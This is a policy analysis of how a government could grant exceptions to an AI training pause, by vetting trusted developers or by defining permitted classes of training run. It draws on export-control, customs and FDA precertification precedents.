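# Authorizing AI training during a pause by trusted developer or by type of training run

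## Pauses, permissions and the two bases for granting them

A pause on AI training is a binding halt on training above some level or of some kind, with stated exceptions. A government can grant exceptions by developer, vetting a company and, if satisfied, letting it train with little further review. Or it can grant them by type of training, describing work that anyone may continue. The choice affects how a dishonest developer might cheat and whether a newcomer can ever catch up with established companies.

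A pause is binding, unlike the delays that companies impose on themselves. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability) to improve later ones. Anthropic chose that delay and can drop it, so nobody needs legal permission to train in the meantime.

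### Training runs and FLOP

The models in question are essentially very long lists of numbers, called parameters, which determine what a model produces from a given input. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft of a federal law, also bases its definition of an AI model on the set of parameters. A training run is one continuous process of adjusting the parameters on data, from the start of that process to the final set of parameters. In a typical run, the software feeds the model a batch of text, computes how far off its predictions were, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, then repeats this with the next batch.

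Post-training is further training of an already trained model. A developer might fine-tune the model on a smaller set of examples, such as legal documents, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Post-training produces much of a model's usefulness and some of its danger, so a pause that covered only the first long training run would leave out a good deal of important training.

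The size of a training run is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP measure the total amount of work, whereas FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is a little under 10²⁵, around which legislators have tended to set their thresholds.

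Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who wrote up a series of workshops on frontier AI regulation in 2023, explained that computation is an appealing measure because regulators can define, measure and verify it fairly easily, and because more of it goes with more capability for a given type of model. They also expected developers to find creative ways of counting it once heavy obligations depended on the number, and compared them to bank customers who split a large transaction to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. The definition of a training run therefore matters, because a developer who can pass off one run as two halves the computation counted for each.

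### Why a pause needs exceptions

A halt without exceptions would stop some of the work that people want a pause for. Removing a dangerous behavior from a model usually means training it further. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the pause bill now before the US Congress, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Suppose a developer found, some months into the pause, that a model already on the market would help an intruder break into a hospital's network. The developer could filter requests before they reached the model, or withdraw the product, but on a literal reading of those terms it could not repair the model itself. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, ties the end of the pause to a new federal regulator having rules and review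 processes in place, so nobody can say in advance how long the repair would have to wait.

Some training has little to do with what worries the advocates of a pause. A large model that predicts the shapes of proteins, for example, cannot plan or hold a conversation, and stopping its training could set back medicine. But an exception for such narrow models is not obviously safe. Toner and Fist left open how to handle them, because advanced versions could pose serious risks of their own.

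Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that AI promises great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He prefers legislation that would slow development, including limits on how fast AI systems can improve their successors. Exceptions to a pause can answer part of his objection by preserving some of the benefits, but they do nothing about a rival state that has not paused. They also weaken the pause, because developers can try to make forbidden work fit an exception.

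### Three forms of permission

Authorization is legal permission to conduct training that the pause would otherwise forbid. A regulator can grant it in three ways. An individual license covers one named run after the regulator reviews that run. Trusted-developer status covers a vetted organization's later runs without a new decision on each, much as the US Commerce Department's Validated End-User program approves a foreign buyer in advance. A run class is a published category of training that is defined by measurable or declared features of the run and open to any developer. For example, an exemption for medical AI is a run class defined by purpose if every developer may use it.

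A company might plan forty post-training runs in a year to correct faults in a model it already sells. If each run needs its own license, the company has to file forty applications and wait for a decision on each. With trusted-developer status, the regulator examines the company once, perhaps looking at its security, staff and record of reporting accidents, and the company can then start each run when it likes. With a run class, the regulator publishes a description of the permitted runs, such as post-training below a set number of FLOP to correct safety faults. Any company, even one the regulator has never heard of, can check its planned run against the description and go ahead if it fits.

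Licensing lets the regulator examine each run most closely, but the work it requires grows with the number of runs. Toner and Fist listed licenses to train frontier systems among the ideas that would be hard to put into practice, because methods of risk management were not settled and government agencies lacked AI expertise. That judgment is three years old, but an agency that must read every application still needs more experts than one that reads a few, and a shortage of experts during a pause would delay safety repairs along with everything else.

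Trusted status saves labor because the regulator vets the developer in advance. The regulator then relies on the company staying as it was when vetted, despite changes in management, financial trouble and new research directions. Authorizing classes of runs takes work to describe each class and check the runs that developers say fit it, and it relies heavily on developers truthfully declaring what they are doing. A legislature can also require more than one kind of permission. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* notes that the pause bill would require government authorization for companies developing advanced models and separate approval of the models before deployment.

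### Entity and activity in financial regulation

Financial regulators have argued for years over whether to regulate firms or what firms do, and their vocabulary fits the choice between trusted status and run classes quite well. In *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (2022), Borio, Claessens and Tarashev of the Bank for International Settlements define an activity-based rule as one that constrains a single activity on its own, whatever the characteristics of the firm that performs it. They define an entity-based rule as one that constrains a combination of activities at the level of the firm.

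Mortgage lending shows the difference. A loan-to-value limit caps a mortgage as a share of the house's price, so under an 80 percent limit a buyer can borrow at most $400,000 against a $500,000 house. Borio and colleagues classify this kind of limit as activity-based. Now suppose a bank holds $100 million of mortgages that all meet the limit, funded with $2 million of its own capital and $98 million borrowed from lenders who can demand repayment at short notice. If the mortgages lose $3 million, the bank is insolvent and stops lending, even though every loan followed the rule. The danger came from the combination of lending and borrowing. A minimum capital requirement is entity-based because it addresses that combination, requiring the bank to hold capital in proportion to its risk-weighted assets.

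The capital requirement also has a gap. If it applies only to banks, a mortgage company that is not a bank can lend the full price of a house with hardly any capital behind it, and business will move there. IMF (2014), by staff of the International Monetary Fund, sets out the problem in a grid of three types of firm and four types of activity. A rule for one type of firm misses an activity that moves to another type, and a rule for one activity misses firms that move to a different activity. Borio and colleagues therefore favor activity-based rules where the activity itself can cause the trouble and a regulator can constrain it separately, and entity-based rules where the trouble comes from the failure of firms that combine activities. They see merit in using both together, as with loan-to-value limits and capital requirements.

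The same reasoning partly applies to training. A developer might train a model under the run class for small runs, use its output as data for a run in another class, and build in stages something that neither class was meant to allow. An inspector who checks each run separately would find nothing wrong, but one who examines the developer as a whole might notice. However, a regulator satisfied with a company's general competence may pay too little attention to one reckless run among a hundred careful ones.

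Two differences from finance need care. Under the definition of Borio and colleagues, what matters is what the regulator takes into account, not who holds the permit. An individual license is therefore activity-based if the regulator reviews only the proposed run, even though a firm holds the license. Trusted-developer status is entity-based to the extent that the regulator considers the firm's security, research and use of its own models together. The second difference is that outsiders are still restricted. A mortgage company outside the banking rules can lend without following them, but a developer without trusted status remains under the pause. Training therefore cannot lawfully move to unvetted firms, and the gap in the IMF's grid becomes a problem of catching those who break the law.

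### Duties on developers and permission to train

Most arguments about regulating AI developers as firms are about which ones should have duties. A coverage trigger is the feature that brings a developer or model under a law's duties. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) describes a Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, that would put the most powerful models through a testing program at the Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day for noncompliance. Developers of covered systems would have to take part and, according to the bill's text on Congress.wiki, hand over code and training data on request. The trigger in such a bill determines which developers have duties to the government, but it does not give any of them permission to do what others may not.

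Triggers and permissions can each rest on the firm or on the run, which gives four kinds of rule with quite different effects on competition:

| Basis | As a coverage trigger | As a permission during a pause |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Large developers owe extra duties; small ones do not | Vetted developers may train; others may not |
| The run | Anyone whose run exceeds a limit owes the duties | Anyone whose run fits the class may train |

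In the top row, the effect reverses from left to right. A duty that falls only on large developers burdens incumbents. Permission reserved for vetted developers is likely to favor those same firms, since they have the security departments and track records to pass the vetting. The result may be entrenchment, a lasting advantage over possible entrants. Duties can also help incumbents if compliance costs are high enough to deter a growing rival, and Toner and Fist warned that powerful companies might capture the regulator. But a rival facing a costly duty can still train if it pays to comply, whereas one without the required status cannot train at all.

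Arguments from finance are easy to misapply here. Borio and colleagues point out that rules meant to keep the whole financial system stable should be stricter for firms with a larger part in it, and that this puts those firms at a disadvantage whether the rules are entity-based or activity-based. *Fintech regulation* (2021), also from the Bank for International Settlements, finds a strong case for more entity-based rules on big technology companies in areas such as competition. Both papers recommend tighter control of large firms, so they are poor support for using trusted-developer status to exempt large companies.

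Part of the argument does transfer. If the danger of a run depends on how well the company guards its models and what it does with them internally, a regulator has good reason to examine the company. But reducing or waiving review of a vetted developer's later runs also requires evidence that vetting predicts how a company will behave in runs it has not yet planned. Barring all other developers requires a reason why an unvetted developer could not safely carry out the same run under the same conditions.

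### Where matters stand in December 2026

No government runs either scheme for AI training. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported in October that Congress had not yet passed a federal AI law and that US policy rested mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders. The Standard notes that one of those orders, Executive Order 14409, rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models.

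The pause bill has House and Senate versions, both introduced in September. Gioino (2026) reported on December 2, in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, that the Senate version had not moved since it went to the Commerce Committee, and that Sanders plans to bring it back when the new Congress meets in January. Other proposals leave training largely alone. According to CNA, the draft that Anthropic has pitched to lawmakers would let the government block a model's release or use in narrow circumstances. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill now under revision, would add disclosure and audit requirements where AI systems help build their successors.

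Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. This improves a pause bill's chances of getting a hearing more than its chances of becoming law. President Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down, and even if every Democrat voted for a pause, they would fall well short of the two-thirds majority in each chamber needed to override his veto.

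## How the Validated End-User program approves a company in advance

The Validated End-User program lets suppliers ship controlled American goods to approved foreign buyers without a separate license for each sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, launched it in 2007. The original program covers buyers in China and India. According to BIS's *Validated End-User Program FAQs*, an approved buyer receives only the same items it could previously get under individual licenses. The program reduces waiting and paperwork.

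BIS tightened other controls on China in the same rule, the Federal Register's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007). The rule required exporters to get a license for about 20 more kinds of product if they knew the buyer would put them to military use.

### What an applicant submits

Suppose a company runs a factory near Shanghai that makes chips for cars. Every few weeks it orders American machines, spare parts or chemicals, and each order has to wait for a license. The company can apply for validated status, or a supplier can apply on its behalf.

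BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* sets out what the application must contain. The company must describe its owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any business it does with government or military bodies. For each item it wants to receive, it gives the export control classification number (a code from the US list of controlled goods), the technical specifications and the intended use. It also gives the address where it will use the items and explains how it will keep records. Someone with authority to bind the company must sign a promise to respect the limits on use and to let US officials inspect the site.

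Officials then decide whether to believe the company's claims. BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* reproduces the November 2024 version of section 748.15 of the Export Administration Regulations, which lists the factors they consider. These include whether the company has worked exclusively on appropriate uses, whether it has obeyed US export law, what technology it plans to develop, which other companies it deals with, and the export controls of the country where the factory is. The section doesn't weight these factors or set a passing score, so two companies with similar records could get different answers. A rejected applicant can ask for reconsideration if it has new information.

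The End-User Review Committee, with members from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, decides whether to approve a company. Its procedures, in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, require a unanimous vote to approve a company or add an item, but only a majority to remove either. If only the four departments vote, Defense can block a company alone but needs two other departments to remove one already approved. The committee has 30 days to decide once all its members have the complete application, not counting time spent waiting for the applicant's answers. A department that disagrees with the decision can escalate it to a higher interagency committee.

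Refusal costs the company fairly little. It can go on applying for ordinary licenses, and the refusal creates no new requirement.

### Limits by item, place and end use

If the committee approves, the company's name goes into a public list in the regulations, along with the items it may receive and the sites that may receive them. According to BIS's FAQs, an approved site may not pass its items to an unlisted one, even within the same company, and some items may go to one listed site but not another. If the chipmaker opens a second factory across the road, it needs an amendment before anyone can ship a machine there under the program.

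Some goods are never eligible, including anything the US controls because of its use in missiles. The company may use or consume eligible goods at its own approved site, but needs BIS's permission to pass them on. The use must be civil in China but may be civil or military in India. In both countries, the regulations also prohibit some dangerous uses, such as work on nuclear or chemical weapons.

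The government vetted the company as a whole but gave permission only for particular goods, at particular addresses, for particular purposes. In Borio and colleagues' terms, the program combined an entity-based judgment with limits on activity. Those limits reduce the damage from a mistaken approval, because a company that fooled the committee about its intentions would still have no right to order items that weren't on its list.

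Some of the limits are also easier to check than others. An inspector can check a machine's location by visiting the address. Its use is harder to check because the same equipment can make chips for cars or weapons, so the inspector may have to trace the chips to their buyers.

### Reports, inspections and revocation

Before the first shipment, the supplier must get the company to certify in writing that it will use the goods properly. The supplier also notifies the company which goods it is sending under the program, so that neither can easily claim later that it thought a shipment had an ordinary license. A firm that re-exports American goods to the company from a third country reports their quantity, value and classification to BIS every year. Both sides keep records, which BIS can examine on site.

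The company has to report any important change, and BIS treats everything in the application as a continuing statement of fact. If the chipmaker told the committee that it had no military customers and later took one on, it would have to report the change even though the application was true when signed.

Validated End-User status has no expiry date. The government can amend or revoke it at any time, and BIS says it will revoke the status of a company that no longer complies or no longer can. But without a renewal date, officials depend on inspections and the company's own reports to notice that something has changed. BIS says that it and its partner agencies met the companies and visited their facilities during the first three years.

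BIS approved its first five companies in China in October 2007. They were Applied Materials China, National Semiconductor, the chipmakers SMIC and Shanghai Hua Hong NEC, and BHA Aerocomposite Parts, a joint venture between Boeing, the materials firm Hexcel and a Chinese state aircraft maker. In January 2008 the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group that tracks sales of weapons-related technology, objected that BHA and Hua Hong NEC had close links to China's military industry.

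The objection concerns a weakness in approving sites. A joint venture may make only airliner parts and pass every inspection, while one of its owners also builds fighter aircraft and learns from the venture's methods. Officials can guard against this only by looking at the owners, which is presumably why the application includes questions about them.

In December 2020, the Commerce Department put SMIC on its Entity List, a list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American goods, citing the company's links to the Chinese military. The 2007 vetting may still have been correct, since a company can change a good deal in 13 years, but a status without an expiry date needs a way to account for such changes.

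### The data-center version of October 2024

A data center is harder to supervise than a factory because its customers can be anywhere. An AI chip may be in the approved building where the records place it while someone in an embargoed country uses it over the internet. BIS created a separate status for data centers in October 2024, through the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). It was open to data centers in countries where advanced AI chips needed a license, except countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

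The committee and its procedures stayed the same, but applicants had to supply much more information. They described the physical security of each site, such as round-the-clock monitoring, and the rules on which employees could enter. They also supplied computer security plans for logging activity, checking the identity of cloud customers, vetting staff and dealing with break-ins. They had to state how much computing power each intended use required, which officials could compare with the number of chips on order. They also named their current and potential customers, unless the law prevented it.

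The committee would also consider whether the applicant's government had given the United States assurances about safe and secure use of the technology. Under the rule, the governments of interested companies would need to approach the Commerce and State departments. A company with excellent security could therefore fail to qualify because its government had not taken part.

Once approved, a data center had to report twice a year on which chips it held, when they had arrived, how it was using its computing power and what each customer was doing with it. BIS could add conditions in individual cases, such as a ban on supplying computing power above some threshold to particular countries. Requiring these reports comes much closer to supervising what a company does than checking where a machine is, but the reports are reliable only if the data center is honest about its customers and the customers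 are honest with the data center.

BIS announced that it would list approved data centers by name and location. There is no clear record that it ever listed one.

### Universal and national status

BIS replaced this version within four months. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide controls on advanced AI chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rule split the data-center status in two. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could seek universal status, a single authorization to build data centers almost anywhere outside embargoed countries. National status was open to companies from more countries but covered only specified locations.

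Universal status came with quotas on where a company could place its computing power. BIS measured this power by total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and added it up across all the advanced chips that the company and its affiliates owned. Under the guidelines in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, a company could place at most 25 percent of its total outside the United States and its close allies, and at most 7 percent in any one country outside that group. A US company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

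For example, an American company with a million identical chips had to keep 500,000 of them at home. It could put up to 250,000 outside the allied group but only 70,000 in any one country there, so it needed at least four such countries to use the whole allowance. If it doubled its stock to two million, the limit for each country rose to 140,000. The quotas therefore restricted where a company could put its computing power without capping the total.

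Holders of national status, by contrast, were limited to cumulative allocations of processing performance, according to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, an official notice to exporters. The White House described the ceiling as the equivalent of 320,000 advanced chips per company over two years. A holder could not raise that ceiling by buying more chips elsewhere.

Both kinds of holder also needed further permission to train the most advanced class of model outside the allied group, or to rent out computing power for a company based outside the group to do so. Without it, they could still fine-tune such a model if the fine-tuning used no more than 25 percent of the operations in its original training. If the original run took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, fine-tuning could use up to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule already combined trust in the developer with limits on the training, because even a fully vetted company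 needed separate permission for some runs.

The security requirements also became much more specific. An accredited outside assessor had to certify each year that a company's data centers met a demanding federal standard. Server rooms could not have windows, and each site needed either roving guards or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.

The rule also addressed theft of model weights, the stored parameters of a trained model. If a connection could send data out fast enough for a thief to extract the weights within six months, the company had to restrict that connection to a narrow set of functions, such as answering users' requests. For one terabyte of weights, that speed is only about 63 kilobytes a second.

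Almost none of this was put into practice. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it. A year later the rule was still legally in effect, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress.

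BIS formally rescinded the earlier rule in a new rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the rescission includes the earlier rule's data-center program. It is unclear whether the simpler October 2024 version of the program comes back into force.

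The replacement relies less on vetting. Katten explains that suppliers need a license if they know a data center will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance, roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. Shipments to five more countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, also need a license, but recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt, subject to monthly reports. Officials can check where a company is headquartered much faster than they can judge its security, but the location of its headquarters is a weaker indicator of risk.

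### How the chip factories lost their status

The original program was broadest for memory-chip factories in China. In 2023, BIS's *Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* allowed the Korean company SK Hynix to receive nearly everything under US export controls that its listed operation in China needed, and exempted it from some restrictions on chip production there. The list still excluded extreme-ultraviolet equipment, which prints the finest circuits.

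Two years later the Trump administration ended the arrangement. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed Intel Semiconductor (Dalian) and the Chinese subsidiaries of Samsung and SK Hynix from the list, effective December 31, 2025. SK Hynix had by then bought Intel's Dalian plant, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*. The law firm adds that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced that its Nanjing site would lose its status on the same date, although the rule did not name TSMC.

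BIS did not accuse any of these companies of misconduct. The rule states only that the committee had decided to remove them. BIS's press release, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), called the program a "Biden-era loophole" and said that the companies would now be on a par with competitors who needed licenses. It pointed out that no American-owned chip factory in China had the same privilege. The program dates from 2007, so the complaint concerns its 2023 expansion. The stated reason was therefore a change of policy, and good conduct did not protect the companies from it.

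At least nine businesses have held the original status, counting the first five and the four that lost it in 2025. BIS may have approved others in between, but its list shows only current holders. Hardly any company can have used the universal or national status, because the government stopped enforcing the rule so soon.

BIS expected the removals to produce 1,000 more license applications a year and estimated the extra work at 495 hours, about half an hour per application. This estimate covers only preparing and submitting the forms, not officials' time or any delay at a factory waiting for a part. The companies had 120 days to apply for licenses, and BIS said it would license them to run their existing factories but not to add capacity or upgrade the technology.

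As it turned out, the companies did not have to return to getting a license for every order. SiliconANGLE's *Samsung, SK Hynix receive US approval to ship American chipmaking gear* (2025) cites a Reuters report that the two Korean companies had received approval for 2026 and would have to apply again each year. TSMC told Reuters that it had an annual license for Nanjing and that its suppliers therefore did not need individual licenses, according to a statement carried by SoylentNews.

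This annual approval saves most of the labor that validated status saved. It also gives the government a fixed date to review the company again, which the original status lacked. The drawback is that a factory plans its investment several years ahead but knows its legal position for only one. This does not seem to have stopped the Korean companies from spending. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, reported in August that both were increasing spending on equipment for their flash-memory plants in China through 2027 and upgrading existing lines. That seems to conflict with BIS's stated policy against upgrades, unless the annual approvals allow more than BIS had announced or the new equipment does not need an American license.

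## Authorized Economic Operators and other schemes that check trusted firms less

Customs officers can open only a small share of the containers that reach a port, so many countries certify firms they consider reliable and inspect those firms' goods less often. A certified firm is called an authorized economic operator, or AEO. The International Chamber of Commerce's *Integration of MSMEs into Authorised Economic Operator (AEO) programmes* lists fewer inspections, less paperwork and faster clearance among the benefits of certification.

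The national programs are modeled on the SAFE Framework, a set of standards that members of the World Customs Organization (WCO), an intergovernmental body, adopted in June 2005. The WCO's *SAFE Framework of Standards* (2018) lists the AEO provisions among the notable additions since then. Each country writes its own version into law, and some agree to honor each other's certificates.

### What a firm has to prove

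The European Union's customs code, *Regulation (EU) No 952/2013* (2013), lets a firm established in the EU's customs territory apply for authorized status if it meets the criteria in Article 39. The firm must have no serious or repeated breaches of customs and tax rules, and no record of serious crime in its business. It must also be solvent and keep records that let customs track its goods. A firm that wants simplified procedures must also show competence through experience or professional qualifications. One that wants lighter security checks must show that it controls access to its premises, screens its staff and knows its business partners.

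Suppose a furniture importer brings in 300 containers a year and customs opens 15 of them. The importer applies for Authorized Economic Operator (AEO) status. Officials compare its invoices with its stock, review its accounts and tax history, and ask who holds keys to the warehouse. If the answers satisfy them, customs might open only three of the next 300 containers. Officials can check all of the criteria with documents and visits, but none concerns what is in the next container. Customs assumes that a firm with good records and a secure warehouse is unlikely to ship anything illegal or let someone else hide it in a shipment.

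### Lighter checks on goods that are already legal

AEO status affects how often customs checks a firm's goods and how much paperwork the firm files, but not which goods the law allows it to import. The furniture importer would need the same permit as anyone else to bring in a protected species of timber. An importer without the status can sell the same sofas, though it will wait longer at the port.

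This makes AEO status a good precedent for inspecting some AI developers less often if they already have permission to train. It is a much weaker precedent for exempting developers from a pause, because those without an exemption could not train at all. The Validated End-User program is a somewhat closer precedent for exemptions, since it replaces licenses that suppliers would otherwise need.

Under a new EU customs code that lawmakers approved in September, online sellers and platforms outside the EU will count as importers and will have to set up in the EU or use a representative there that holds trusted status (Eunews 2026). A foreign seller without an EU office will therefore need a trusted representative to sell to European customers, but it can hire any that qualifies. A developer not authorized to train during a pause could do something similar only if the law let a trusted company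 train models on its behalf, which would raise the question of who controlled the run.

### How much trade the trusted firms carry

Trusted firms handle a large part of world trade. The equivalent program in the United States is the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (C-TPAT), which US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) started in November 2001. *Supply Chain Security* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the program had almost 11,000 members in August 2025. They accounted for over 51 percent of US imports by value in the 2023 fiscal year. In the EU, AEOs handle most trade, according to the Council of the EU's *Position of the Council at first reading* (2026), the text of the new code.

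The International Chamber of Commerce says smaller firms' participation remains low, even though the programs could make trade easier for them. South Africa may not be an exception, even though small and medium-sized businesses make up 61.89 percent of its AEO register, according to Freight News' *Towards more inclusive trade*. If 95 percent of a country's traders are small and only 62 percent of its AEOs are, a large trader is still about 12 times as likely to have the status as a small one.

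This is presumably partly because much of the cost of certification is fixed. A firm with 30 containers a year needs written security procedures just as one with 30,000 does, but it avoids far fewer inspections by having them. The new EU code requires officials to consider a small firm's characteristics when they assess it, and requires guidelines to help small firms apply.

### What auditors found in the American program

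C-TPAT has three tiers. A firm enters the first after CBP reviews its documents, and can already receive some benefits. It moves to the second when specialists have validated its security practices, and to the third if those practices exceed the minimum. Each step up can lower the risk score that CBP's computers give the firm's cargo, which makes an inspection less likely.

GAO has criticized the validation for two decades. In 2005, GAO's *Cargo Security* described how CBP granted benefits after reviewing information that importers had reported about themselves and checking their history of violations. The report's subtitle described the result as "limited assurance of improved security." By 2008, CBP had set minimum security criteria and introduced tiers, but GAO found that CBP still struggled to measure whether the program improved security. An earlier GAO report also called *Supply Chain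 Security*, published in 2017, found that a faulty database had changed the dates on members' certificates and security profiles, which delayed validations. CBP has since fixed the problems that led to the 2017 recommendations.

According to the 2026 audit, from fiscal year 2020 to 2024 CBP recorded about 215,000 security incidents in the cargo supply chain, such as seizures of drugs or counterfeit goods. C-TPAT members were involved in roughly 2,200 of them, or about 1 percent. Only 480 members, about 4 percent of the total, were involved in any.

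Comparing the members' 1 percent share of incidents with the half of the country's imports they carry is unfair for several reasons. Express consignments, which are mostly small parcels, made up 81 percent of all incidents. Without them, about 41,000 incidents remain, and the members' share could be as high as 5 percent. GAO also found that the count of members' incidents left out those that field offices identified or members reported themselves. The count rose fourfold between 2023 and 2024, which CBP officials attributed to a change in what they recorded.

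Even with better records, CBP should expect to catch members less often, because it inspects them less. Suppose members and other importers each ship 10,000 containers, and 100 containers in each group hold drugs. If officers open 1 percent of the members' containers at random and 5 percent of the others', they will find about one drug shipment among the members and five among the others. The members will look five times as honest, although both groups behave identically. To learn whether members deserve more trust, CBP would have to inspect random samples of both groups' containers at the same rate, which would take back a little of the benefit it promised members.

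CBP's follow-up was also weak. Its guidance called for an investigation, called a post-incident analysis, whenever a member was involved in an incident, but GAO counted 35 such analyses in five years, for some 2,200 incidents. CBP officials said that the guidance was out of date and that they investigated only when the program's leaders asked them to. GAO counted 166 of the 480 members as suspended or removed, but the records contained so many duplicates that the true number may be lower.

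One airline shows how this can go wrong. In September 2021, officers seized prescription medicine in its cargo, and CBP decided not to investigate and didn't record why. The airline was involved in 37 more incidents before CBP suspended it in October 2023. CBP reinstated it in April 2024, and over the next six months it had another 76 incidents, including one on the day it was reinstated. GAO found no sign that CBP took further action that fiscal year.

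An airline carries other people's packages, so the 76 incidents do not prove that it did anything wrong. But CBP could only find out whether the airline was at fault by investigating, and it had promised to inspect the airline's cargo less. The program also did not update its security requirements between 2001 and 2020, although the law has called for annual reviews since 2006.

### Trust and Check, and access to the firm's own data

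The new EU code is meant to address some of these weaknesses. AEO status will continue, with an on-site visit and a thorough check at least every three years. The code also creates a higher status, called "Trust and Check," for traders willing to give customs access to their electronic systems.

An applicant needs at least two years of regular customs business, and officials must have had access to its data for the last three years before they decide. The other criteria are similar to those for an AEO. The main addition is an electronic system that gives officials data on the movement of goods and their compliance with the rules, as close to real time as technically possible. Where relevant, officials also get access to the trader's accounting system, its customs, commercial and transport records, and its tracking of goods.

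In return, a Trust and Check trader can release some goods itself. If the furniture importer had this status, a container could go straight to its warehouse, where the importer would carry out certain checks and put the sofas on sale without waiting for a customs officer. It could also supply part of the data later and pay duty periodically. But it could not release goods that need prior approval under another law. If a safety authority had to approve a shipment of toys, for example, the importer would have to wait like any other importer.

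The code also has several ways to withdraw trust. Customs must check each trader thoroughly at least every two years, including with a visit. Traders must report changes in their ownership, solvency or business model, and customs can suspend their status while it assesses the changes. Customs must suspend the status of a trader involved in fraud. Because a national authority might be lenient, the new EU Customs Authority can also check traders and recommend suspension. If the national authority does not do enough, the European Commission can call for suspension or revocation.

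Access to a trader's data makes it easier for customs to spot changes between visits. If an importer's records show 500 sofas arriving and its sales records show 700 leaving, an automated check can flag the mismatch that night. But the trader still produces most of the data. An importer that hides drugs in a sofa will record only the sofa, so customs still needs to open some containers.

Trust and Check is now law but has hardly begun. The official text, EUR-Lex's *Regulation* (2026), is dated September 16 and was published three days later as Regulation 2026/2108. It took effect the day after publication, but most provisions apply only after 12 months, according to Mondaq's *The EU's Largest Customs Overhaul in Decades is Almost Final* (2026). Presumably no trader holds the status yet. The central computer system through which traders will share much of their data starts in July 2028 for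 online sales and March 2031 for other traders who volunteer, and everyone must use it by March 2034, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). It will be several years before there is evidence on whether the scheme works.

### The precertification of medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried something closer to trusted-developer status. Many software products that help diagnose or treat disease count as medical devices, and the FDA reviews many of them before sale. A company may want to release a new version of its software every month, far more often than it would change a hip implant. In 2017, the agency launched a pilot to test whether it could vet companies and then review their products less. It chose nine, including Apple, Samsung, Roche and a diabetes nonprofit called Tidepool.

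FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* describes the Pre-Cert design, in which the FDA would first judge a company's organizational excellence in areas such as patient safety, product quality and cybersecurity. It would then decide whether a particular product needed review before sale, and any such review would be shorter than usual. After the launch, the company would supply data on the product's performance in practice so that the agency could check that it was still safe and effective.

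For example, a vetted company might make an app that warns people about an irregular heartbeat. The FDA would already know how the company tests software and handles complaints, so it could focus on whether the app detects irregular heartbeats. If users reported many false alarms, the agency could reassess both the app and the company.

The pilot ended in September 2022 with a final report, FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022). According to the law firm Nelson Mullins' *FDA Concludes Software Pre-Cert Pilot Program, Noting Federal Legislative Action is Needed*, the agency concluded that fast-changing software could benefit from a new regulatory framework, but that this would take an act of Congress. Under existing law, a device needs review according to its own type and risk, and the FDA could not waive that review just because it trusted the manufacturer.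 *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, adds that at least one expert had warned the agency about this early on.

The agency had also struggled to test the idea within its existing powers. It used an established route for new kinds of low- and moderate-risk devices. But an approval there opens an easier path for similar devices from any company, so the FDA could not limit the benefit to companies it had vetted. An AI regulator would face the same obstacle if a pause law provided only for licenses to individual training runs, because it could not turn these into trusted-developer status by policy.

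The pilot provides very little evidence about whether precertification is safe, because nine volunteer companies with a handful of products were too few to show whether vetted companies make fewer dangerous mistakes. One of the nine, Pear Therapeutics, filed for bankruptcy in April 2023, which illustrates why customs officials ask about solvency.

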